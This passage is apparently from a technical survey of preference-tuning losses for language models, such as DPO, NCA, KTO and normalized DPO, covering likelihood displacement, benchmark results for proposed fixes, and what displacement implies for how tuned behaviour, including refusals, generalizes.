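The fall in probability did no visible harm in chat. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral models were trained on UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four responses each. GPT-4 then scored them out of 10 on MT-bench, a test of conversation. InfoNCA scored 7.63, NCA 7.52 and DPO on one pair per prompt 7.34. Human raters preferred NCA to DPO in 59.4% of comparisons and InfoNCA to DPO in 56.9%. Using four responses instead of two raised the average score of InfoNCA and NCA across two benchmarks from 81.9 to 83.5. Training DPO on all six possible pairs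 from each list brought no clear gain. Liu and colleagues saw gains from using all pairs, but their responses came from the model they were training, whereas those in UltraFeedback came from various other models.

Reasoning tasks gave a different result. Chen and colleagues trained two models on UltraInteract, a dataset of preference pairs for reasoning problems. In the table, GSM-Plus and SVAMP are sets of school-level word problems, HumanEval is a programming test, and the average covers eight benchmarks.

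| Model and training | GSM-Plus | SVAMP | MATH | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 28.5 | 26.9 | 5.8 | 28.1 | 24.5 |
| 7B, DPO | 12.1 | 34.1 | 6.4 | 31.7 | 25.5 |
| 7B, NCA | 32.3 | 65.3 | 11.7 | 26.8 | 35.7 |
| 8×7B, before | 57.6 | 85.9 | 40.1 | 61.0 | 56.3 |
| 8×7B, DPO | 55.8 | 67.3 | 35.3 | 47.6 | 50.1 |
| 8×7B, NCA | 61.5 | 86.8 | 41.6 | 62.8 | 57.9 |

NCA's ten-point lead over DPO with the smaller model is less impressive than it looks, because nearly three-quarters of it comes from SVAMP and one similar set of word problems. The smaller model had also never gone through SFT on the preferred solutions in UltraInteract, so NCA's upward push may have substituted for that training. The larger model had gone through it, and NCA raised its average by only 1.6 points, while DPO lowered it by 6.2. In that case, the anchor mostly prevented a decline.

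Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and programming, where good answers are rare and the preferred response is often the correct one. They think DPO may be better for general instructions. They found that DPO sometimes collapsed under particular settings or when the model moved far from its starting point, while NCA did not.

### Judging one response at a time

NCA still needs several responses to the same prompt to compute the shares. KTO, from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, needs only single responses with a label of desirable or undesirable. The name refers to Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory says that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. In the notation of *SLIME* (2026), with $\Delta(y)$ for the change in log-probability, the loss for one response is

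$$\text{desirable: }\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta(y)-z_0)\big)\big]\qquad\text{undesirable: }\lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta(y)-z_0)\big)$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model, which equals the average $\Delta$ over responses that the trained model generates. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ can compensate for an imbalance between desirable and undesirable labels. If the weights are equal and the gap in $\Delta$ between a desirable and an undesirable response is fixed, the loss is lowest when the desirable response is as far above $z_0$ as the undesirable one is below it. So KTO also has an anchor, but it moves as the model changes.

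Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into single examples and found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO still matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. These comparisons measure answer quality and show that a model can learn from absolute labels without pairs. In tests by Chen and colleagues, KTO scored lower than DPO on MT-bench (7.12 against 7.34) and slightly higher on AlpacaEval. Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded that no single loss is best in every case.

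In *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (DDRO), Higuchi and Suzuki (2025) train the language model to estimate a different absolute target, the ratio between a response's probability among preferred outputs and its probability among unpreferred ones. They prove that with enough data DDRO converges to the true distribution of preferred outputs, even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

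A ratio has a definite size, so a common shift changes the loss. But the ratio has no upper limit, and it is infinite for a preferred response that never occurs among the unpreferred outputs. According to *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026), DDRO's ratio often diverges and makes training unstable. The paper instead divides by a mixture of preferred and unpreferred outputs. With equal parts of each, the ratio can't exceed 2.

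### One response that stands for all the rest

The losses above replace DPO. In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO has an anchor in its ideal form, and that the anchor disappears only when the loss is estimated from labelled pairs.

They split the loss into two parts, and for a single pair the split is a matter of algebra:

$$-\ln\sigma(s^+-s^-)=-\tfrac12 s^++\tfrac12 s^-+R(s^+-s^-),\qquad R(z)=\ln\big(e^{z/2}+e^{-z/2}\big)$$

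The first part, called the optimizer, is pointwise. It pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down, each by a constant amount. The second part, the regularizer $R$, is lowest when the two implicit rewards are equal. It doesn't change when the responses are swapped, so computing it requires no preference label.

When the loss is averaged over every possible pair of responses, the optimizer pushes each response up or down in proportion to its win rate minus one half. The regularizer then covers all pairs, including those nobody has judged, so it ties the labelled responses to all the others. Ordinary DPO computes the regularizer only on the labelled pairs, where it depends only on the gap between the two responses and so doesn't fix their level.

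Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so Guo and colleagues treat all the unlabelled responses to a prompt as a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. The regularizer then compares each labelled response with the other labelled responses and with the hyper response.

In the earlier example, outcomes A and B had the same DPO loss, although the preferred response became more likely in A and far less likely in B. If the hyper response has an implicit reward of zero and its two comparisons, $R(s^+)$ and $R(s^-)$, are added with equal weight, the loss becomes 1.975 for A and 2.004 for B, so minimising it favours A.

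The extra comparisons also give the loss a minimum at a finite distance. In DPO, the optimizer's push never weakens, and the regularizer's push on a labelled pair can approach the same strength but never exceed it, so a wider margin always lowers the DPO loss. With the two extra terms, the minimum lies at implicit rewards of +0.76 and −0.76, or 7.6 nats in each direction at $\beta=0.1$. If the weights make the regularizer too weak, the loss again has no minimum, and Guo and colleagues work out how to guarantee one.

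Since neither part of the loss needs a preference pair, the method also works with other kinds of feedback. Guo and colleagues tested it on pairs, numerical ratings, and good-or-bad labels, including extremely unbalanced ones. They report that it eliminates "likelihood underdetermination", their term for the loss leaving the level unfixed.

All these experiments set the implicit reward of the hyper response to zero instead of computing it. This is nearly exact for long responses because the unlabelled responses hold almost all the probability both before and after training. Their total probability hardly changes, so the logarithm of the ratio of the two totals is close to zero.

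One can read the hyper response as a language-model version of the virtual candidate in calibrated ranking, because its reward, like the virtual candidate's score, is fixed at zero. In a language model, a reward of zero means that a response is as likely as it was under the reference model, whereas in search an engineer has to give zero a meaning by choosing a grade for the virtual candidate.

The difference an anchor makes is largest when training has already gone wrong. Suppose that the preferred response has become 20 nats less likely and the rejected one 60 nats less likely, at $\beta=0.1$. Their implicit rewards are −2 and −6. From there, the losses push on the two implicit rewards as follows:

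| Loss | Push on preferred | Push on rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.018 | −0.018 |
| KTO, reference point at zero | +0.105 | −0.002 |
| DPO with hyper response at zero | +0.399 | +0.480 |
| NCA | +0.821 | −0.001 |

Under DPO, training has nearly stopped because the margin is already wide. Adding a third response at −10 under the Plackett–Luce loss would leave the upward push on the best response at 0.018. The anchored losses push the preferred response's probability back up. The anchored loss that includes the hyper response also pushes up the probability of the rejected response, which has fallen further than that loss requires. Shared parameters can still weaken or redirect these pushes.

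### An anchor in the wrong place

The pointwise losses in Liu and colleagues' comparison also have anchors, and they produced the worst models. Liu and colleagues conclude that training needs comparisons between responses as well as the label values. The position of the targets may be just as important.

The squared-error loss is lowest when each response's implicit reward equals its label. An average response has a label of 0.5, so with $\beta = 0.05$, its log-probability would have to be 10 nats higher than under the reference model. A model can't achieve this for responses in general, because the average change in log-probability over responses sampled from the reference model is never positive. It can come close only by memorizing the particular responses in the training data.

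The logistic version has a more sensible centre, since a label of 0.5 corresponds to no change, and it did better on both tasks. But its target for a response that wins 80% of the time is still an increase of 28 nats in log-probability. NCA's targets are more consistent with the limit on total probability. The target values of $e^{s_i}$ average exactly one across each list, so at $\beta=1$ gains in probability for some responses are matched by losses for others. At smaller values of $\beta$ the match is no longer exact, and the targets in nats grow too.

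Liu and colleagues also limited their tests to summaries and dialogue, where many answers are acceptable and the level matters least. On similar tasks, Chen and colleagues found little difference between InfoNCA and NCA, even though InfoNCA lowered the probability of preferred responses and NCA raised it.

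## Whether pairwise losses that protect the preferred response give better models

Most proposed fixes keep the preference pair and change how the loss uses it. Preventing the preferred response's probability from falling doesn't necessarily improve the model's answers, but papers often present success at the first as proof of the second.

### The balance between the two pushes

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, give a simple way to compare the fixes. If a loss depends only on the log-probabilities of the two responses, a training step always moves the parameters in the direction

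$$d^+g^+-d^-g^-,\qquad d^+=-\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\log\pi(y^+\mid x)},\qquad d^-=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\log\pi(y^-\mid x)}$$

where $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The model and the data determine these gradients. The loss determines only $d^+$ and $d^-$, the strengths of the upward and downward pushes, which are equal in DPO.

Let $r=d^+/d^-$ be the ratio of the two strengths and $\rho$ the cosine similarity of the two gradients. If $\rho$ is positive, a small step raises the preferred response and lowers the rejected one when

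$$\rho\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|}<r<\frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|}$$

Chen, Wu and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Both responses become less likely below it and more likely above it. In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, with squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the band runs from 1.25 to 1.8. DPO's ratio of 1 falls below the band. The band narrows as the two gradients become more alike, so any fix of this kind has a narrower range of workable ratios when the responses are similar.

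### Adding a likelihood term

The most common fix adds an SFT term for the preferred response. The version that Pang and colleagues used is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{n^+}\log\pi(y^+\mid x),\qquad r=1+\frac{\alpha}{n^+\beta c}$$

Here $n^+$ is the length of the preferred response in tokens, and $c$ is the factor in the DPO gradient that shrinks as the model separates the pair, so the ratio grows during training. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the settings Pang and colleagues chose, the ratio starts at 1.1 for a response of 200 tokens. It reaches 1.25 when the implicit rewards are 1.4 apart and 1.8 when they are 2.7 apart. If the gradients stayed as they are in the example, the probability of the preferred response would fall at first and then rise, and its rise would eventually raise the probability of the rejected response too.

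With the term, the log-probability of preferred solutions rose on all three reasoning tasks, and accuracy was higher than with plain DPO. Accuracy on GSM8K was 73.1% with or without running SFT first. Further rounds, each with new solutions from the latest model, raised it to 81.6%. Generating solutions from the updated model helped more than adding pairs to a single round, since two rounds reached 78.0% and one round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8%. These results all come from on-policy training where the preferred solutions have correct final answers. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the term is necessary when the responses come from other models.

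Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), a method from machine translation, also adds a likelihood term but drops the reference model:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CPO}}=-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\beta\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi(y^+\mid x)$$

In tests by Chen, Wu and colleagues, CPO often raised the ratio to the top of the band or above it, and both responses became more likely. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.3 on six benchmarks after CPO and 44.8 after DPO. This difference is too small to show that CPO is better, given standard errors of up to 3 points on some benchmarks.

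### A floor under the preferred response

Arka Pal and colleagues proposed their own fix, DPO-Positive, in *Smaug*, along with their report of the fall. It subtracts a penalty inside the sigmoid:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPOP}}=-\ln\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta(y^+)-\Delta(y^-)-\lambda\max\big(0,-\Delta(y^+)\big)\big]\Big)$$

While the preferred response is at least as likely as under the reference model, the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. Once it drops below that level, the ratio of the upward push on the preferred response to the downward push on the rejected one jumps from 1 to $1+\lambda$. A likelihood term, by contrast, keeps pushing the preferred response's probability up however likely it already is.

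Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback with both fixes and with their own method, normalized DPO, which penalizes changes in the combined likelihood of the pair. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 23.7 | 21.7 | 9.0 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 20.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
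| DPO-Positive | 18.2 | 15.9 | 4.4 |
| Normalized DPO | 25.5 | 25.0 | 9.9 |

The likelihood term left two of the three models worse than before training, and the Llama model far worse. DPO-Positive didn't improve any of them. One likely reason, given by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, is that weaker models wrote most of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, so a strong model gets worse by imitating them. This doesn't explain the OLMo result, because that model was weak to begin with. But on AlpacaEval 1, an easier version of the test, the likelihood term raised OLMo's win rate from 58% to 67%.

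On seven benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, however, DPO lowered the average score of all three models by 1.6 to 3.3 points, while DPO-Positive raised it by 0.8 to 1.4. DPO-Positive seems to have preserved the models' knowledge without improving their chat performance. The likelihood term had inconsistent effects on these benchmarks, with changes of +3.9, +0.5 and −4.9 points.

### When the preferred response holds and the model still gets worse

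Training can damage a model in other ways even when preferred responses stay as likely as before. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 pairs about company filings. The paper used a loss it calls regularized preference optimization (RPO), with log-probabilities averaged over tokens and a likelihood term weighted at 0.5. Over eight runs, the log-probability of preferred responses barely changed, rising by an average of 0.05 nats per token, while that of rejected responses fell by 14.2 nats per token.

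Yuan then tested the models on three tasks. Accuracy at extracting details from a filing hardly changed (97.5% before training, 97.0% after), and accuracy at writing tool calls fell from 98.8% to 95.2%. Accuracy at sorting questions into five categories fell from 93.8% to 63.6%. Partway through training, about a fifth of the answers on this last task were not valid categories, such as the invented label "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2".

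The preference data contained no examples of sorting questions or of extraction, so missing coverage alone doesn't explain the difference. Yuan did not train a model without the likelihood term, so the experiment can't show whether the term limited the damage or contributed to it. The push against the rejected responses was also extreme, since a drop of 14.2 nats makes a token about 1.5 million times less likely. This figure depends on how it is measured, because Yuan trained with the model's weights compressed to 4 bits, and the margin was less than half as large on the uncompressed model.

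### Do the two losses conflict?

Research on calibrated ranking found that a pointwise loss and a softmax loss are lowest for different scores, so training on their sum minimizes neither. Adding a likelihood term to a pairwise loss can create a similar conflict. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model, and raters prefer A to B 80% of the time. The SFT loss on the preferred responses is lowest when A is four times as likely as B, a log-probability gap of 1.39 nats. The DPO loss is lowest when the gap is $1.39/\beta$ nats, or 13.9 at $\beta=0.1$, so the two losses agree only at $\beta=1$.

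Most preference datasets, however, have only one judgement per pair. Giving the preferred response all the probability then minimizes the SFT loss and also brings the DPO loss to zero, so in theory the two losses do not conflict.

In a real model, the conflict can return through shared parameters. SFT on preferred responses tends to make rejected ones more likely too, which works against the ranking term. *Rethinking DPO* argues that if the likelihood term has enough weight to fully correct DPO, it dominates the update. This fits the Llama model that Im and colleagues trained with the term, which gave the preferred response the higher implicit reward in only 37.7% of unseen UltraFeedback pairs, compared with 74.7% after plain DPO. But 37.7% is worse than guessing, and a model that merely imitated preferred responses should do better, so the run may have gone wrong in some other way.

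The mathematics runs did not have this problem. On GSM8K, the margin kept widening with the likelihood term in place, and accuracy improved. Whether the two losses work together evidently depends on the data. The losses worked together when the preferred responses were correct solutions, mostly from the model itself, but not when those responses were chat answers of mixed quality from many models.

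### Weakening the push against the rejected response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, leave the preferred half of the loss alone and multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Shift}}=-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y^+)-f\,\beta\Delta(y^-)\big),\qquad r=\frac1f$$

In the example of gradient entanglement, one step changes the preferred log-probability by $4-5f$ and the rejected one by $5-9f$:

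| Factor $f$ | Preferred | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1.0 | −4.0 | +3.0 |
| 0.7 | +0.5 | −1.3 | +1.8 |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |

The preferred response gains probability, but the margin grows more slowly. Yang and colleagues derived this trade-off for a single step. The trade-off requires the two gradients to have a positive inner product, which they found for 71% of UltraFeedback test pairs with a Llama 3 8B model after SFT.

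Full training runs showed the same trade-off. Smaller factors made preferred responses more likely but reduced the share of unseen pairs that the model ranked correctly. Even a factor of 0.99 clearly raised the probability of preferred responses, and it left the ranking almost unchanged. With a factor of 1.05, the model soon wrote unreadable text.

A 5% change in the balance of the pushes seems too small to cause a collapse by itself. The collapse is better explained by the change's effect on the overall level of the two responses' probabilities. Adding a constant $w$ to both implicit rewards changes the difference inside the sigmoid by $(1-f)w$. At $f=1$ the constant cancels, as it does in any translation-invariant loss. When $f<1$, the loss falls if both responses become more likely, whereas when $f>1$ it falls if both become less likely, with no limit on how far they can drop. These two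 runs are among the best evidence that DPO barely constrains the level, because a small change in $f$ in either direction was enough to move it.

The effect on quality is much weaker than the effect on likelihood. With $f=0.95$, the perplexity of unseen preferred responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 under DPO. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so the log-probability of the preferred responses was about 1.4 nats per token higher. Yet neither model beat DPO on MT-Bench at this setting. Llama 3 8B scored 6.44, compared with 6.51 under DPO, and Qwen 2 7B scored 6.88 under both losses. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings, some of which change the factor during training, and seven beat DPO with Llama and three with Qwen.

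They also report that models with a factor close to 1 consistently beat DPO in direct comparisons. But the judge in those comparisons received the dataset's reference answer and instructions to consider how close each reply came to it. The test therefore partly rewards resemblance to the dataset, which the method is designed to increase.

Other losses change how much they weaken the push against the rejected response as training goes on. Huang and colleagues' ACPO loss for image models computes the scaling factor for this push from the current rewards, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* reduces the push only once the rejected response has become unlikely.

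### Replacing the KL divergence

Idan Pipano and colleagues trace the problem further back, to the penalty for drifting from the reference model. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, they replace the KL divergence with a more general measure of distance:

$$D_f=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f(t_y),\qquad t_y=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

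Repeating the derivation of DPO with this penalty gives the loss

$$-\ln\sigma\big(\beta f'(t^+)-\beta f'(t^-)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the case $f(t)=t\ln t$. Its slope is $f'(t)=\ln t+1$. The ones cancel, and the result is DPO. The derivation requires $f'(t)$ to go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero, which ensures that the best model gives every response some probability.

Resisting displacement takes a further condition. Pipano and colleagues prove that the same loss also follows from a different problem, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the training data. In that problem, a model can move probability to unseen responses at no cost. Let $\rho_y$ be the reward of a response in the data and $\rho_{\max}$ the highest reward of any unseen response. With the KL penalty, if the optimal model gives any probability to unseen responses, it satisfies

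$$\ln t_y+1=\frac{\rho_y-\rho_{\max}}{\beta}$$

A prompt has so many possible responses that some unseen response is usually at least as good as the one in the data. The right-hand side is then zero or negative, and $t_y$ can be at most $1/e$ (about 0.37), where $t\ln t$ is lowest. Both preferred and rejected responses therefore lose at least 63% of their probability. Pipano and colleagues call a function displacement-resistant if its lowest point is at $t=1$ or higher, so that the penalty never decreases when a response's probability falls below its starting value.

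Their own choice, SquaredPO, uses $f(t)=\tfrac12(\ln t)^2$, which is lowest at exactly 1. The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SquaredPO}}=-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\ln t^+}{t^+}-\beta\,\frac{\ln t^-}{t^-}\right)$$

The factor of $1/e$ is the smallest fall that the theory gives for DPO. If the best unseen response has a reward higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the response in the data falls by 11 nats with the KL penalty and by 1.7 nats with SquaredPO's penalty. The fall under SquaredPO illustrates why the group calls its condition necessary but does not claim to have proven it sufficient. The theory also describes optimal models, which training may never reach.

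The shape of the loss suggests a more practical reason why SquaredPO protects the preferred response. At $\beta=0.01$, the setting in the experiments, the DPO margin has to widen by 500 nats before the two implicit rewards are 5 apart. SquaredPO reaches the same difference when the rejected response has fallen by just 4.7 nats and the preferred one hasn't moved. Widening the difference further barely lowers the loss. The preferred response also can't rise far, because $\ln t/t$ peaks at $t=e$, and the loss pushes it back down once it is more than 1 nat above its reference level. The loss works more by switching both pushes off early than by restoring the balance between them.

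This fits the results from Reddit summaries, where SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training but hardly improved the model. After a single pass, SquaredPO and DPO performed about equally on general chat, with length-controlled win rates of 29.2% and 29.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and scores of 7.92 each on MT-Bench. Pipano and colleagues used settings that suit DPO and did not tune them for SquaredPO.

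They also tested χPO, an earlier loss whose function is lowest at 0.57, between DPO's 0.37 and SquaredPO's 1. After four passes, χPO won 48.3% of comparisons with the untrained model, which also put it between DPO and SquaredPO. This order matches their theory, though the three losses also differ in other ways.

### Holding the pair's likelihood steady

Normalized DPO, which did best in the AlpacaEval 2 comparison above, adds a penalty to a length-normalized DPO loss:

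$$\lambda\left(\ln\frac{\bar\pi(y^+)+\bar\pi(y^-)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)^2,\qquad \bar\pi(y)=\pi(y\mid x)^{1/n}$$

where $n$ is the length of the response, so $\bar\pi$ is a kind of average probability per token. Im and colleagues present the penalty as a way to keep the pair's total probability fixed, so that none of it goes to unseen responses. For long responses this can't be what it does, since two responses of 200 tokens have almost no probability to lose. The penalty is better understood as an anchor for the average token.

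The penalty pushes the probabilities of both responses up, including the rejected one, when the combined figure falls below its starting level, and pushes them down when it rises above that level. A likelihood term has no such upper limit, which may be why it did so much worse on the same data.

The penalty pushes up the least likely tokens most because they have the largest gradients, so the few tokens that fall most under DPO get the strongest push. With the penalty, these tokens fell much less, and the changes in other tokens looked about the same as before. Preferred responses stayed at roughly their original likelihood. Im and colleagues think the concentration of the drops in a few tokens also explains why DPO can improve a model while lowering the probability of preferred responses, since most of each response is unaffected.

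Normalized DPO has the most consistent quality results of any fix in this group. It beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with all three models, by 0.9 to 3.3 points. It also did better on the knowledge benchmarks, where its average changed by −1.0, +3.0 and +0.7 points, compared with −2.8, −3.3 and −1.6 for DPO. Length normalization without the penalty did less well, so the penalty accounts for some of the improvement.

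The same penalty did little to improve SimPO, which is related to DPO but has no reference model and already averages over tokens. The win rate fell slightly for two models. For OLMo it rose from 5.2% to 8.7%, but its scores on the knowledge benchmarks fell by a further 4.1 points.

### Adjusting the balance during training

Chen, Wu and colleagues use their band to correct the two pushes during training. They target the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale, $r^*=\|g^-\|/\|g^+\|$, which leaves the most room for error in either direction. Their method, reward calibration, multiplies the upward push by $\sqrt{r^*/r}$ and divides the downward push by the same factor. In the running example, $r^*$ is 1.5, and one step would raise the preferred log-probability by 0.8 and lower the rejected one by 1.2, so the margin would grow by 2.0 instead of DPO's 3.0.

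Measuring full gradients for every pair would take a lot of computation, so the method measures them only in the output layer, or in the last trainable part of the model, and keeps a running average over recent steps. This added less than half an hour to an 11-hour run. But the right ratio differs between pairs, and an average can't give each pair its own.

With calibration, preferred responses more often kept their probability, usually after a short initial dip. This held for models from 410 million to 7 billion parameters and for several losses besides DPO.

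Mistral-7B averaged 24.3 over six benchmarks after plain DPO and 36.4 with calibration. This headline improvement of 12.2 points in quality is probably weak evidence about displacement.

| Training of Mistral-7B | MMLU-Pro | BBH | ARC | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.66 | 29.12 | 22.70 | 37.60 |
| DDRO | 11.66 | 29.12 | 22.70 | 0.00 |
| DPO with calibration | 30.31 | 44.83 | 60.92 | 38.21 |

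Nearly all of the gain comes from the table's first three benchmarks, which test general knowledge and reasoning. The plain DPO model scored exactly the same on these as a DDRO-trained model that solved no GSM8K problems, and the scores on MMLU-Pro and ARC are close to chance. But the DPO model solved GSM8K problems about as well as the calibrated one, which a broken model would be unlikely to do. An evaluation error therefore seems more likely than damage from DPO. The other Mistral runs without calibration averaged between 35.9 and 36.4, and calibration changed those averages by less than half a point.

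The results on Pythia-2.8B are better evidence. A judge model preferred the calibrated version to plain DPO in 70.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. The learning rate in those runs was over 300 times the rate used for Mistral, which would have made harm from DPO more likely. On Qwen2.5-7B, calibration raised DPO's benchmark average by only 0.5 points.

### Likelihood and quality side by side

| Fix | Preferred responses | Quality, compared with plain DPO |
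|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term, mathematics | Rose | GSM8K: 73.1% against 61.8% |
| Likelihood term, chat with Llama | Not reported | AlpacaEval 2: 4.1% against 21.7% |
| Likelihood term, company filings | Level | No DPO run; one task fell from 93.8% to 63.6% |
| DPO-Positive, chat with Llama | Not reported | AlpacaEval 2: 15.9% against 21.7% |
| DPO-Shift, factor of 0.95 | Much more likely than under DPO | MT-Bench: 6.44 against 6.51 (Llama), 6.88 for both (Qwen) |
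| SquaredPO, one pass | Fell, but less | AlpacaEval 2: 29.2% against 29.6% |
| SquaredPO, four passes | Fell, but much less | Wins over the untrained model: 51.0% against 34.7% |
| Normalized DPO, chat with Llama | Roughly level | AlpacaEval 2: 25.0% against 21.7% |
| Reward calibration, Pythia-2.8B | Usually held after an early dip | Won 70.6% of comparisons |

Controlling the likelihood of preferred responses is fairly easy, and changing one coefficient by 1% can do it, but this doesn't automatically produce better models. The large gains appear where the preferred responses are correct solutions, or where plain DPO had probably damaged the model through long training or a high learning rate. In ordinary chat training, keeping the likelihood near its starting level helped somewhat, and raising it above that level mostly didn't help. Razin and colleagues used CHES to filter the pairs, which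 improved refusals even though the likelihood of the preferred responses kept falling.

Most of these comparisons come from the people who proposed the fix. Yuan cites a broader test by Li (2026), in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed plain DPO after a statistical correction for the number of comparisons.

### What current training recipes use

Developers of open models have adopted some of these ideas, often for practical reasons. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes the recipe closest to the research. The recipe adds a likelihood term with a weight of 0.2 to DPO, and the report, citing Pang and colleagues, calls this term crucial for performance. The recipe also leaves the tokens that end a response out of the loss, a technique from Llama 3. These tokens are the one part of a response that every pair shares, so by the same reasoning as in gradient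 entanglement, training would otherwise push their probability both up and down.

Another variant averages the implicit reward over tokens. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) uses this length-normalized DPO and credits it to Lambert and colleagues, who developed the open Tülu 3 models. Averaging keeps long responses from dominating, but it doesn't determine the level of the two averages, because shifting both by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. It also changes the ratio of the upward push to the downward push to $r=n^-/n^+$. If the preferred response is twice as long as the rejected one, the upward push is only half as strong as the downward one, so the preferred response's probability is more likely to fall.

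*EngGPT2* (2026) calls its preference stage APO, the abbreviation for the anchored losses of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, but describes it as following the DPO approach. Its developers saved 16 versions of the model, one every 100 steps, and explored ways of averaging their weights, a technique taken from SmolLM3. Some averages favoured earlier versions for stability, which limits the effect of late training, when the damage from DPO tends to appear, without changing the loss.

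Other recipes rely on fresh data. *Ministral 3* (2026) uses online DPO, with a reward model as the judge. The developers report that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than either SFT or DPO on fixed data. They also consider it particularly important for preventing artifacts such as responses that never end. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses standard DPO on a fixed dataset, followed by online DPO. The developers kept the first stage because it improved the model's abilities across the board.

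## What the failure implies for how aligned behaviour generalizes

Developers use preference tuning to change how a model behaves on prompts that aren't in any dataset, but likelihood displacement gives a reason to doubt that the change carries over. Developers often check progress by counting how many unseen pairs of responses the model ranks correctly. A deployed model, however, samples from all possible responses according to their absolute probabilities, which the ranking doesn't determine. A model could therefore rank every tested pair correctly and still behave badly, perhaps on prompts that nobody tested.

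The first part of this argument is arithmetic. The last part is an empirical claim, and far less evidence supports it.

### A correct ranking and a worse model

Suppose a model can respond to a dangerous request with refusal A, refusal B, or a harmful answer. In the training pair, refusal A is preferred to refusal B.

| | Refusal A | Refusal B | Harmful answer | Margin of A over B (nats) | Refusal rate |
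|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 90% |
| After | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 2.30 | 22% |

After training, refusal A is ten times as likely as refusal B, up from twice as likely. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.616. The model ranks the pair correctly, but it gives the harmful answer 78% of the time. The refusal experiment by Razin, Malladi and colleagues produced a similar drop in refusals in real models, on both training and test prompts.

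Comparing the probabilities of refusal A and the harmful answer would reveal the problem here, but that test can fail with longer responses. Suppose the harmful answer has a million equally likely wordings. After training, each has a probability of 0.78 millionths, so refusal A is still over 250,000 times as likely as any one of them. Comparing implicit rewards would reveal the change, but only if the test pairs included harmful answers, because the log probability of refusal A has fallen by 1.10 nats while that of every harmful wording has risen by 2.05.

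A model can also learn to rank answers that it can't produce. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained Pythia-1B on pairs of routes through graphs. In each pair, the preferred route was a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every point of the graph once and returns to the start, and the rejected route was not. The model's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, but the model wrote no correct cycles, even for graphs in the training set.

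They also proved that, in general, correct answers can score higher than incorrect ones while remaining very unlikely, because an implicit reward measures the change from the reference model. If correct answers start with a total probability of one in a trillion, a gap of 1 in implicit reward at β = 0.1 need not raise that probability by more than a factor of about 22,000, to roughly one in 45 million. The experiment shows that learning to rank doesn't create an ability, but the task was far too hard for the model to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show that learning to rank destroys one.

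### Many tuned models rank the pairs wrongly too

Preference tuning often fails to get even the ranking right, although the argument so far assumes that it does. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the tuned models they tested did so for fewer than 60% of pairs on common datasets.

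This measure, ranking accuracy, is stricter than the one most papers report, which compares implicit rewards. Comparing implicit rewards counts a pair as correct if training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one, even if the rejected response remains more likely.

Chen and colleagues also worked out how well a model would rank if it optimized its objective perfectly. If a share $a$ of raters prefers $y^+$, the ideal model satisfies

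$$\frac{\pi^*(y^+\mid x)}{\pi^*(y^-\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

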